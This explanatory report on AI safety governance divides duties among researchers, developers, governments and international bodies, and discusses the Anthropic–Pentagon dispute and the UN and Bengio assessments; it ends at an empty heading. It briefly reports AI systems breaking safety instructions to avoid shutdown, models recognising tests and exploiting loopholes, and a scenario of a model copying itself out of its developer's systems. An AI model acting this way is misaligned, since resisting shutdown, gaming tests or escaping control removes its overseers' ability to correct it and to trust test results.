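# Who Is Responsible for Frontier AI Safety: Researchers, Developers, Governments and International Bodies

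## The four groups of actors and what each can do

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the agents that companies build on them. Such a model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A company trains the program on enormous amounts of text, images and code, adjusting the weights until it predicts that material well. Further training enables it to answer questions, write software or reason through a problem. An agent is a model with tools that let it run code, use websites and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed. The frontier is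 awkward to define in a rule because it moves. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines it by ability alone, with no threshold of size or computing power. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations.

Two kinds of severe risk dominate the discussion. The first is that people may use a model to do harm they could not otherwise do, above all to break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues describe, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal and state-linked groups already use general-purpose models in their attacks. The evidence on biological weapons is thinner. Several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the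 models would help a novice make such a weapon. It remains unclear how far the difficulty of obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work would still prevent this. The second risk is that a system acts against its operators' intentions. In laboratory experiments, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid shutdown. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions and growing evidence that they sometimes do not.

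### Who the groups are

The scientific community consists of researchers in universities, institutes and non-profit groups who study AI risks and do not answer to the developer whose model they study. It overlaps with independent evaluators, which are organisations outside government and the developer that test models or review a developer's safety claims. Developers are the companies that train frontier models and decide how people may use them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Safety researchers who work for a developer count as part of the developer because their employer controls what they can see and publish.

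National policymakers are legislatures, ministries, regulators and the government AI institutes that test models and advise the state, such as the UK AI Security Institute. This group also includes US states, because they pass their own AI laws, though federal law can override those laws (preemption). The European Union is included too because, although it is not a nation, it makes laws that bind companies directly. International bodies are organisations or standing forums whose members are states, such as the UN, the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies) and the World AI Cooperation Organization.

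| Group | Controls | Knows | Can compel | Gains from caution | Loses from caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific community | Research methods, published findings | What developers release or let outsiders examine | Nobody | Credibility, if its warnings hold up | Access and funding, if its findings are unwelcome; credibility, if its warnings prove wrong |
| Developers | Training, safeguards, access, release | Training data, internal test results, unreleased models | Their staff, and customers through terms of use | Trust, fewer accidents and lawsuits | Time, revenue, position against rivals |
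| National policymakers | Law, public money, access to their market; in a few countries, chip exports | What developers disclose and what government institutes find | Companies within their jurisdiction | Safer citizens and infrastructure | Investment, and standing against other states |
| International bodies | Agendas, joint assessments, common terms | What member states and appointed experts bring | Nobody, unless states have agreed to be bound | Standing as a neutral forum | The participation of powerful members |

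The columns on gains and losses describe incentives, and people in every group sometimes act against theirs.

Developers have the strongest position of the four groups. Private companies made 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Institutions in the United States produced 59 such models that year, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. "Notable" is a wider category than "frontier", so control of the most capable models is probably even more concentrated. The companies choose the training data, safeguards, users and release date. According to the textbook chapter *Key issues*, when OpenAI first offered outsiders its early language model GPT-3, no regulator had reviewed the model's abilities and no standard safety test applied. Some jurisdictions have since passed laws on the subject, but companies still make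 the initial decision to release a model.

Scientists, by contrast, cannot compel anyone to act, and most cannot afford to replicate the models they study. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies also work with internal systems more capable than any they sell. Outside researchers therefore tend to study older or smaller models. Their advantage is that others may believe them because they have nothing to sell, but they can easily lose that trust. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the difficulty in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026): governments want assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence if their assessments are to be taken seriously.

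Only governments can force a company to do something it does not want to do. According to the textbook chapter *National Governance*, the EU's AI Office can demand information from a developer, evaluate its model and order corrections under the AI Act. A developer that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A few governments can also control access to AI hardware. ASML in the Netherlands dominates the production of the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan dominates the manufacture of those chips, and NVIDIA in the United States dominates their design. The United States restricts exports of the best chips. But this power is very uneven. In 2025, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and all other countries had 10%. A government with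 neither a developer nor a chip-maker on its territory can still set conditions for selling into its market, but this works much better for a market the size of the EU than for a small country.

International bodies mostly convene and advise. The UN panel has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity (United Nations, 2026), and its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing any. Governments discussed its first report in Geneva in July 2026, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In November the panel published a brief which, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), advised countries that they can adapt open models or build narrower systems instead of competing at the frontier. A day later, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The General Assembly limited the panel to non-military AI, and Qiao and colleagues,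 who wrote for an international forum based in China, also left out military uses. This leaves a large gap in the shared assessments, in an area where states trust each other least.

### Why no group can do the job alone

The main economic reason not to leave safety to developers, even if they have the knowledge and the controls, is the externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one whose decision causes it. Suppose that an extra month of testing would cost a developer $50 million in lost sales and reduce the expected harm from its model by $400 million, and that the developer would bear a tenth of that harm itself through lawsuits and lost customers. The testing is then worth only $40 million to the company, so a company that considers only its own accounts releases the model now, although society as a whole would be far better off if it waited. In general, if H is the harm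 avoided, C is the cost of caution and s is the share of the harm that the developer bears, caution benefits the company only if s × H is greater than C, but it benefits society whenever H is greater than C.

The figures are invented, but Bengio and colleagues describe a real case with the same structure. When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim suffers psychological and social harm that is not included in the cost of the product. They add that competition makes the problem worse, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one.

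The argument has two limits. First, delay also harms users, who go without a useful product, so C in the formula should be larger for society than for the company. Second, s is not zero, because reputation, liability and employees' consciences all raise it. Developers have taken precautions that no law required. In 2025, for example, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage the risks of more capable models. The externality should therefore lead developers to take some precautions, but too few. The size of the shortfall is hard to estimate, because Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence on how well the voluntary measures work over time.

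The second problem is information asymmetry, which makes the first harder for outsiders to correct. A developer knows things that outsiders do not, including what data it trained on, what went wrong during development and how the model did on internal tests. It has good reasons to keep some of this private, such as protecting trade secrets and making the model harder to attack, but secrecy also makes safety harder to check. Experiments have shown that filtering the training data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous biological knowledge, yet an outside auditor who cannot learn what was in the data cannot tell whether the company did this. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share, despite some legal duties to disclose, and that assurance of safety therefore rests largely on the developers'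 goodwill. It compared this unfavourably with medicines and aircraft, where independent assessment is standard. This conclusion is not fully independent of the *International AI Safety Report*, which the panel cites on this point. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the report, also co-chairs the panel.

Governments could in principle order developers to hand everything over, but many would struggle to use it. Most governments lack the technical staff to follow the changes and adapt their rules, and the UN panel says this is true of advanced economies as well as poor ones. The best systems also improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law usually takes years. Existing agencies may also be poorly suited to the task. *National Governance*, drawing on work by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, contrasts frontier AI with self-driving cars. The main danger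 of a self-driving car is to people on the road, and a traffic safety agency already handles that. A frontier model may raise questions of national security, employment and elections at once, and no single regulator has both the remit and the competence to address them all.

Qiao and colleagues examined public records from 24 countries, 13 of them high-income, up to the end of August 2026. About two-thirds of the countries had reasonably stable arrangements for monitoring risks. Fewer than 40% had them for adversarial testing and safety audits, and only about a quarter for reporting incidents and near misses. These figures record only whether arrangements exist on paper and in public, so a country that tests models in secret would score badly. The report's contributors include people from companies with an interest in the subject, among them Alibaba Cloud and Huawei. Still, the pattern fits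 the UN panel's finding, reached by other means, that institutions have come first and the practical ability to check a model has lagged behind.

Even a government with excellent staff and full access would have limited power beyond its borders. A company can train a model in one country and sell it in many others, and the harm may occur where courts and regulators have no authority over the company. A developer may also move to wherever the rules are lightest. Open-weight models make regulation harder still, because anyone can download, run and modify them, and nobody can recall them after release. The UN panel advises that countries may do well with narrower systems of their own. This would reduce their dependence on foreign suppliers, but it would do much less to protect them from attackers abroad, who could still use frontier models.

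International rules also have drawbacks, so not every rule should necessarily be international. Bengio and colleagues point out that states give up some sovereignty, have less room to try different rules and may negotiate for years with countries whose priorities they do not share. Qiao and colleagues would divide responsibilities according to who actually controls the model, its permissions and its use, who has the information and who can respond. That principle is hard to object to, but in practice the developer has both the control and the information, and it also has the clearest financial reason to hurry.

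### From Bletchley to 2026

The present arrangement took shape in about three years. On 1 November 2023, at a summit in England, 28 countries including the United States and China, together with the EU, agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The declaration names misuse and loss of control as the main concerns and describes many AI risks as "inherently international in nature". It says that all actors have a role, but that those developing frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, which they should meet through testing, evaluation and other suitable measures. It sets no penalty for failing to do so and leaves each country to make policy under its own laws. In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, 16 companies made voluntary safety commitments, according to the UK government. Binding law aimed at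 frontier developers followed in 2025, with the EU's duties for general-purpose models applying from 2 August. In 2026, AI agents from several developers entered real computer systems belonging to outside organisations.

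## Deciding who is responsible for which task

Five questions help to decide which actor should do a task: who controls the system, who has the relevant information, who can act at the least cost, who has legitimate authority, and who is free of conflicting interests. The answers often point to different actors.

Control means the practical ability to change what a system does. A developer can retrain a model, add a filter or close a customer's account, while a university cannot do any of these things to a model it does not own. Control can also pass to the organization using the model. Once a hospital connects a model to its patient records and lets it send messages, the hospital decides what the model can access, and the developer may never know. Information is also divided. The developer knows most about how its model fails, but a bank knows more about fraud against its customers, and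 an intelligence service knows more about who is trying to steal the model.

The third test assigns the task to the actor that can prevent the harm most cheaply, which lawyers and economists call the least-cost avoider. Suppose that attackers can trick a model into revealing private data. The developer could fix the fault once for $2 million, or each of the 5,000 companies using the model could block the trick for $10,000, which comes to $50 million, so the developer should do it. If the fault affected only 20 unusual installations, the customers could deal with it for $200,000 in total, so they should do it instead. The test doesn't determine who should pay, because the customers could still compensate the developer through a higher price.

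Authority matters because some tasks involve deciding what risks other people should bear. A developer may know better than anyone how likely its model is to help an attacker, but nobody elected the developer to decide how much of that risk the public should accept. Legislatures and the agencies they delegate power to have a better claim to decide this within their own borders. An actor should also not be the only judge of a question if it gains from one of the answers. Developers earn money from releasing models, and governments may want a model for their armed forces or want a domestic company to win. Independent evaluators have a milder conflict of interest if they depend on a developer for fees or access.

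No actor passes all five tests for deciding whether to release a new model. The developer does best on control, information and cost, the government on authority, and an independent evaluator on freedom from conflicting interests. It therefore makes sense to split the task. Control, information and cost matter mainly for choosing who performs a task, freedom from conflicting interests matters most for choosing who checks it, and authority matters most for choosing who can overrule the result. However, splitting a task takes time and requires giving more people access to secrets. A government may also overrule a decision badly if it does not understand it.

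### Three published answers

Qiao and colleagues propose a principle based on control, information and ability to respond. It covers the first two tests and comes close to the third, although it is based on who can act, not who can do so most cheaply. Their list of priority actions is shortened below.

| Actor | Duties |
|---|---|
| Government bodies | Set requirements and boundaries of responsibility for high-risk uses; use safety commitments and verification records when deploying or buying AI; coordinate responses across departments; run supervised trials; support local evaluation and training |
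| Businesses that develop AI | Keep records of development, tests, releases and updates; give evaluators what they need while protecting secrets; put safeguards in place |
| Businesses that apply AI | Define where a system operates, what it may do and how people can intervene; record and respond to problems; report risks back to the developer |
| Research institutions, evaluation bodies and standards organisations | Develop test methods; test and verify independently; state uncertainties and conflicts of interest; interpret standards; help to assess the harm from incidents |
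| International organisations and forums | Exchange methods; align standards; connect countries for joint exercises; match regional needs with technical resources |
| The public, users and civil society | Report risks and harms; take part in public oversight |

Most of these duties are sensible, and it is useful to separate companies that develop AI from companies that apply it. But the list doesn't include anyone who may stop a release, or any consequences for neglecting a duty. It puts less emphasis on authority and conflicts of interest than on control.

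A year earlier, the same programme's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2025) gave national governments the "primary responsibility" for leading and regulating AI safety. Governments were to pass laws, set up testing and certification for high-risk systems, and monitor risks from research through to use. The World Internet Conference also warned that rules made by only one kind of actor would lose legitimacy and public trust, and that large technology companies might gain so much influence over policy that regulators ended up serving them ("regulatory capture"). It called for a platform under the UN with some power to oversee states.

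The two reports differ less than this suggests. In the 2025 report, leading developers were also expected to take responsibility for assessing the risks of their frontier models, and the 2026 report still leaves rule-making to governments. Their approaches would probably differ most when a government has authority but little ability. Under the 2025 approach, the government would get the task and help to catch up, while under the 2026 approach, more of the task would go to whoever can already do it.

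Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge co-led both reports, and Qiao Qian of Renmin University of China joined them for the second. The drafting groups came from Chinese institutions. The other contributors included Chinese developers, such as MiniMax, and foreign experts from universities, standards bodies and research groups. Neither report lists a large American developer as a contributor. The reports are therefore evidence of what Chinese institutions and some foreign experts can agree on, but they do not show that the companies with the most capable models would accept the duties.

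Mengesha gives a third answer in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, calling developers' safety frameworks the "natural anchor point" for coordination. Developers already publish these frameworks, which contain triggers for adding safeguards or withholding a model, so other actors could build on them. But the frameworks mostly assume that prevention will work. For example, they do not cover what cloud companies and governments should do if a model copies itself out of a developer's systems but cannot then improve itself.

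Mengesha also argues that the externality problem applies to emergency planning, which is a good reason not to leave it to developers. An anchor for coordination therefore has less than primary responsibility. In Mengesha's scheme, a public authority collects and compares everyone's plans.

### Whether governments can do what the reports ask

Giving governments the final say achieves little if they cannot use it. The assessment of 24 countries by Qiao and colleagues offers some evidence of whether they can. It covers six areas, including technical safety and accountability, divided into 22 indicators. Each indicator is based on several of the assessment's 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the law gives AI developers specific obligations. The answers place a country in one of five tiers for each indicator, from S (the highest) through A, B and C to D. Each tier has its own conditions,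 and a country receives the highest tier whose conditions it meets, rather than a tier based on its number of yeses. Tiers S and A count as "relatively stable arrangements".

The indicator on boundaries of responsibility, for example, counts how many of five parties have legal duties: developers, companies that provide AI services, organisations that deploy them, end users and regulators. A country reaches tier A if its laws cover at least four of the five and an authority has acted on those laws, or issued formal guidance under them, since 2024. Covering three parties is enough for tier B, even without any action, and covering one is enough for tier C.

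| What governments have to do | Share of the 24 countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Set and update standards | About two-thirds |
| Pass laws and adopt national policies | More than half |
| Coordinate agencies and give regulators powers | More than half |
| Verify compliance independently | More than 40% |
| Respond to incidents and learn from them | About 40% |
| Control AI agents' permissions and trace their actions | About one-third |
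| Settle the boundaries of responsibility | About one-quarter |
| Control deployment | About one-fifth |

Governments thus seem to find it easier to write standards than to intervene, though part of the gap comes from the conditions for each tier. To reach tier A for standards, a country needs national AI standards, participating membership of the international standards committee on AI, and one supporting arrangement, such as a published plan. Tier A for deployment controls requires an authority that has suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024, so a country with excellent powers but no occasion to use them could rise no higher than tier B.

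Public documents can show that a law is in force, that an agency exists or that a regulator has published a decision. They omit whatever a country keeps secret, and they cannot show whether the agency's staff understood the model they examined or whether the company obeyed. The researchers chose the countries partly because public information was available, so the shares may be more favourable than they would be for the whole world. The researchers also worked mainly at Chinese institutions and rated China alongside its rivals. Publishing the conditions for every tier reduces the concern about bias, because others can repeat the scoring.

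A bigger problem for assigning responsibility is that the assessment credits a country for work by its companies and research institutes as well as by its government. A country can reach tier A for adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, through results published by domestic organisations, including developers. A country with a large developer could therefore score well even if its government could not test a model itself. The indicator for deployment controls is more informative about governments because it requires official action, and only about five of the 24 countries pass it. This is a strong reason to build governments' capacity before relying on their power to overrule developers, but not a reason to deny them that power.

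### Open-weight models

A developer loses control of an open-weight model once it publishes the weights. Before the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The new model still scored far higher than the previous one, which got 33%. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). After that, it could not make anyone install a safer version, and people who download the weights can try to train the missing knowledge back in.

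Under these tests, responsibility shifts when a model is released. Before release, it lies with the developer, which has control and most of the information, and can act once on behalf of everyone. Afterwards, control passes to whoever runs a copy. A cloud company or a business building a product can take on duties such as limiting what the model may access and keeping logs. A criminal will ignore such duties, so the police and the organisations that have to defend their systems must do the remaining work.

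Qiao and colleagues propose releasing open models in phases according to their abilities and the risk of misuse, with safety tools, restrictions on use, and records of later use and redistribution. Phased release is the strongest of these ideas because the developer acts while it still controls the model. Restrictions on use mainly bind people who already intended to obey the law. Records will always be incomplete because a website can log who downloads a file but not who receives a copy from that person.

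Open release also has benefits that can be overlooked when responsibility is centred on the developer. Outside scientists can examine the weights directly, which they cannot do with a closed model, and small countries can run the model without depending on a foreign company. A general rule against open weights would therefore be hard to justify. But a regulator can order changes to a closed model after release, whereas any power to overrule the release of open weights must be used beforehand. The developer should answer for the decision to publish and for foreseeable misuse, and companies that build on the model should answer for the permissions they give it. Somebody else should judge whether a score such as 81% is low enough, because the developer has an interest in the answer.

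### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments have the best claim to overrule others, but they are also customers of AI developers. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

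On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might spy on the government or sabotage its systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March.

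Each side had support from some of the five tests. The Pentagon controlled how it used the model. Anthropic's limits were only contract terms, and the company could neither enforce them technically nor see what the Pentagon was doing. Anthropic knew more than the Pentagon about how the model might fail but less about military operations. The Pentagon had the stronger case on authority, and Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, that a supplier on which the military depends creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses.

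Anthropic's lawyer argued in court that a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). An ordinary customer cannot also forbid other companies to trade with the supplier. The Pentagon was negotiating for better terms while holding a public power to punish a refusal, so it failed the test of conflicting interests even though it passed the test of authority.

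Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. Judge Rita Lin in California first ruled for the company on 26 March, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reports. On 27 August she gave final judgment on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a fair procedure, though she accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked. By then the government had backed away from its argument that Anthropic had secret access to deployed models, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind.

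The federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon. It refused to suspend the parallel designation on 8 April, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the defence secretary's job. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and feared that a heavily restricted model might shut down during a military operation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It warned that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in late November. Morse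 (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The courts were deciding how far the Pentagon could go against a company that refused its terms, not whether AI should control weapons or watch citizens. Congress would be better placed to decide that, since it has democratic authority and does not run the operations in question. Without a law from Congress, the limits depend on what each supplier can negotiate. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised its concerns, which shows how weak a contractual limit is when the customer can replace the supplier.

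### Who performs, who checks and who can overrule

The matrix below uses the five tests to assign responsibility for the main tasks. The assignment is defensible and differs from current practice in many countries. An empty cell means the actor has no formal role. The column for national policymakers includes courts.

| Task | Scientific community | Independent evaluators | Developers | National policymakers | International bodies |
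|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks | Performs | Checks | | | Checks |
| Set limits on acceptable risk | Checks | | Performs | Can overrule | |
| Make law | Checks | | | Performs; courts can overrule | |
| Test a model before release | | Checks | Performs | Can overrule | |
| Verify developers' promises | Checks | Performs | | Can overrule | |
| Contain an incident | | Checks | Performs | Can overrule | |
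| Limit misuse of a released open-weight model | | Checks | | Performs; courts can overrule | |
| Limit a government's own use of AI | | Checks | | Department performs; legislature checks; courts can overrule | |
| Restrain competition between developers | Checks | | | Performs; courts can overrule | |
| Restrain competition between states | | | | Performs | Checks |

The matrix's row on limits is the most contested. Someone who starts from the authority of governments, as the World Internet Conference did in 2025, would have governments set the limits from the beginning. In the matrix, developers propose them because they know their models best, but this is safe only if a government can overrule the developers in practice.

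A blank cell causes failure when everyone assumes someone else has the job. In the row on released open-weight models, the developer's cell is blank because the developer has lost control of the model. Suppose a researcher finds a dangerous fault in such a model. The developer publishes a corrected version but does not know who runs the old one. The companies running it do not see the notice, and no agency has a list of them. The fault remains even though everyone has acted reasonably. A blank cell usually shows up as a warning that nobody had a duty to receive. Some blanks are deliberate. For example, nobody can overrule a scientific finding, because other scientists should answer it with evidence. The row on competition between states also has nobody who can overrule, but that blank is a weakness because a state that breaks a promise faces no higher authority.

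Giving one actor two roles in the same task causes failure when that actor judges its own work. If developers both performed and checked the tests before release, outsiders would learn little from a favourable result. In the row on a government's own use of AI, all three roles fall in one column, which works only if the department, the legislature and the courts are truly separate. Giving two actors the same power can also cause problems. In the Anthropic case, two courts reviewed parallel designations and reached opposite results within a month, so the company won under one law and remained excluded from Pentagon contracts under the other.

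Two checkers can help if neither relies on the other. If each misses a fault 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both miss it only 4% of the time. But if each works less carefully because it expects the other to be thorough, each might miss half of the faults. Both would then miss 25% of them, compared with 20% for one careful checker. It is therefore better to give each checker a complete task and have it report before seeing the other's findings.

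Mengesha proposes a registry that could reveal gaps and overlaps before an emergency. A public authority would maintain a set of scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file plans stating what they would do, what would trigger it and what resources they would commit. Reviewers would compare the plans. Good plans could help a company qualify for public contracts, and a company that failed to act as promised could forfeit a bond. Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might file plans they have neither the means nor the intention to carry out, and that a full registry could make everyone feel better prepared than they are. Regular exercises would expose some empty plans, especially if the organisers did not announce the scenario in advance.

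## Establishing what is known about the risks

Governments that disagree about AI policy can still agree on some of the facts, and scientific assessment is meant to establish which ones. Studies use different models, tests and definitions, so a minister could find a paper to support almost any policy. Assessors collect the studies, judge how much weight to give each, and report what the evidence as a whole supports, how confident they are and where they disagree. The United States and China may never agree on chip exports, but both could accept that a model's behaviour in a test does not reliably predict its behaviour in use.

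A government will accept a statement of what is known about the risks only if it trusts the people who wrote it. A review by researchers from one country or one company may be correct and still persuade nobody abroad. The two main international assessments therefore draw experts from many countries, leave the text to those experts and make no policy recommendations.

### The International AI Safety Report

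The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 asked for a shared report on the science. The UK government commissioned it, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and the UK AI Security Institute runs its secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Montreal. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) on 3 February 2026.

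A team of more than 30 people writes the drafts, led by Bengio, two lead writers and the chapter heads. Outside specialists comment on the early versions. A consolidated draft then goes to a group of senior scientists, companies, civil society organisations, and an advisory panel to which 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member. The writers consider all the comments and adopt those they find appropriate. Nobody outside the team has a veto, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text. The usual count of more than 100 experts behind the report therefore includes the advisers as well as the writers.

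The 29 nations with government nominees include China, India and Saudi Arabia but not the United States, although many US academics took part. The 18 companies that reviewed the draft include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but no Chinese company.

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, gives no policy advice because its purpose is to inform governments that want different policies. If it recommended licensing developers, for example, the governments' nominees would have to negotiate over policy, and a government that disliked the advice would have a reason to reject the evidence too. Readers can easily miss the distinction between evidence and advice, as the title of IISD's summary shows. Choosing which risks to cover is also a judgement. The second edition covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright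 and environmental damage, which the first edition included.

The evidence is much stronger for some risks than for others.

| Risk | What the evidence supports | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Scams, blackmail and intimate images | Criminals use AI for all of these | How common and how severe the harm is |
| Manipulation | In experiments, AI text can change beliefs as effectively as human text | How far real campaigns will use it; so far few do |
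| Cyberattacks | Criminal and state-linked groups use AI | Whether attackers or defenders gain more |
| Loss of control | Models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them | Whether future systems could escape control for good; those of 2025 could not |
| Jobs | No effect on total employment so far, but signs of weaker demand for young workers in some occupations | The size of later effects |

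Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice. The middle column is therefore less certain than it looks, because much of what is known about new models comes from these tests. This leaves policymakers with what the report calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for proof, the harm may happen first.

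### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI through resolution 79/325 in August 2025. After an open call for candidates, the Secretary-General proposed 40 names, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. The vote was 117 to two, with the United States against. The members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. They elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs.

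Panel members promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. UN staff organise the work, and those who help with drafting answer to the panel on substance. The panel first met in March 2026 and finished its preliminary report within three months, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The report represents a broad consensus, so no member has to endorse every sentence.

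The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covered many more topics than Bengio's team, including education, farming, children's safety and the treatment of minority languages. It reported that the best AI score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. It found that leading developers had begun to restrict models that exceeded risk thresholds, but that the developers set those thresholds themselves and nobody else verified them. It counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to codes of ethics, and found that few include any measure of whether they work.

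Evidence from many countries is useful because the same technology can have different effects in different places. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by roughly 15%, relative to other workers, in the occupations most exposed to AI. Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. Models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, so safety tests in English would miss failures specific to those languages. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

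The panel also listed questions it could not answer with confidence, including how much AI adds to the risk of an engineered pandemic and whether faster work on individual tasks will raise output across whole economies. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio said at the launch that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

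### A comparison with the climate panel

The model for both bodies is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. Like them, it does no research of its own and avoids prescribing policy. The main difference is that governments approve the summary of each IPCC report line by line, in a meeting with the scientists.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
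|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley summit, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 | Two UN agencies, 1988 |
| What governments do | 29 nominate an adviser each | Appoint the members | Nominate authors and approve the summary |
| Who controls the text | Chair and writers | Members | Authors; for the summary, authors and governments |
| Pace | About once a year | Once a year, with briefs in between | Six full assessments from 1990 to 2023 |
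| Scope | Emerging risks from the most capable systems | Benefits and risks outside the military | Climate science, effects and responses |

Governments find it hard to disown a summary they approved line by line, because each had the chance to object to every sentence. Line-by-line approval also lets a reluctant government weaken the wording, and it takes years. The last two IPCC assessments ended in 2014 and 2023. The UN panel on AI cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that pace continued for eight years, the length would double at least 13 times, so an assessment on the IPCC's timetable would be out of date when it was published.

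The two AI assessments gave up this political weight for speed and control of the text. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres calls the panel "fully independent". That fairly describes who decides what the panel writes, but the panel still needs money. It thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, without publishing the amounts. Bengio's report depends on one government for much of its administration. If that government lost interest, the report would be easier to end than a body that the General Assembly created.

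Neither Bengio's Safety Report nor the UN panel has enough standing to make powerful governments listen. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports that the organisers of the February 2025 Paris summit relegated discussion of the first Safety Report to a back room. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* records that the United States took part only at working level in July's UN Global Dialogue, for which the panel wrote its report. The UN panel probably has more weight with poorer countries, because they helped to appoint it and it deals with their concerns. Bengio's narrower report is probably more useful to the governments of countries with frontier developers. Requiring governments to approve a report formally would not guarantee their continued support. The United States helped to approve IPCC summaries for decades, but in January 2026 President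 Trump announced that it would leave the IPCC.

Besides Bengio, the two assessments share Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who were senior advisers to the Safety Report and also sit on the UN panel. A government that distrusted one assessment would have little reason to treat the other as a separate opinion.

### What scientists ask for on their own account

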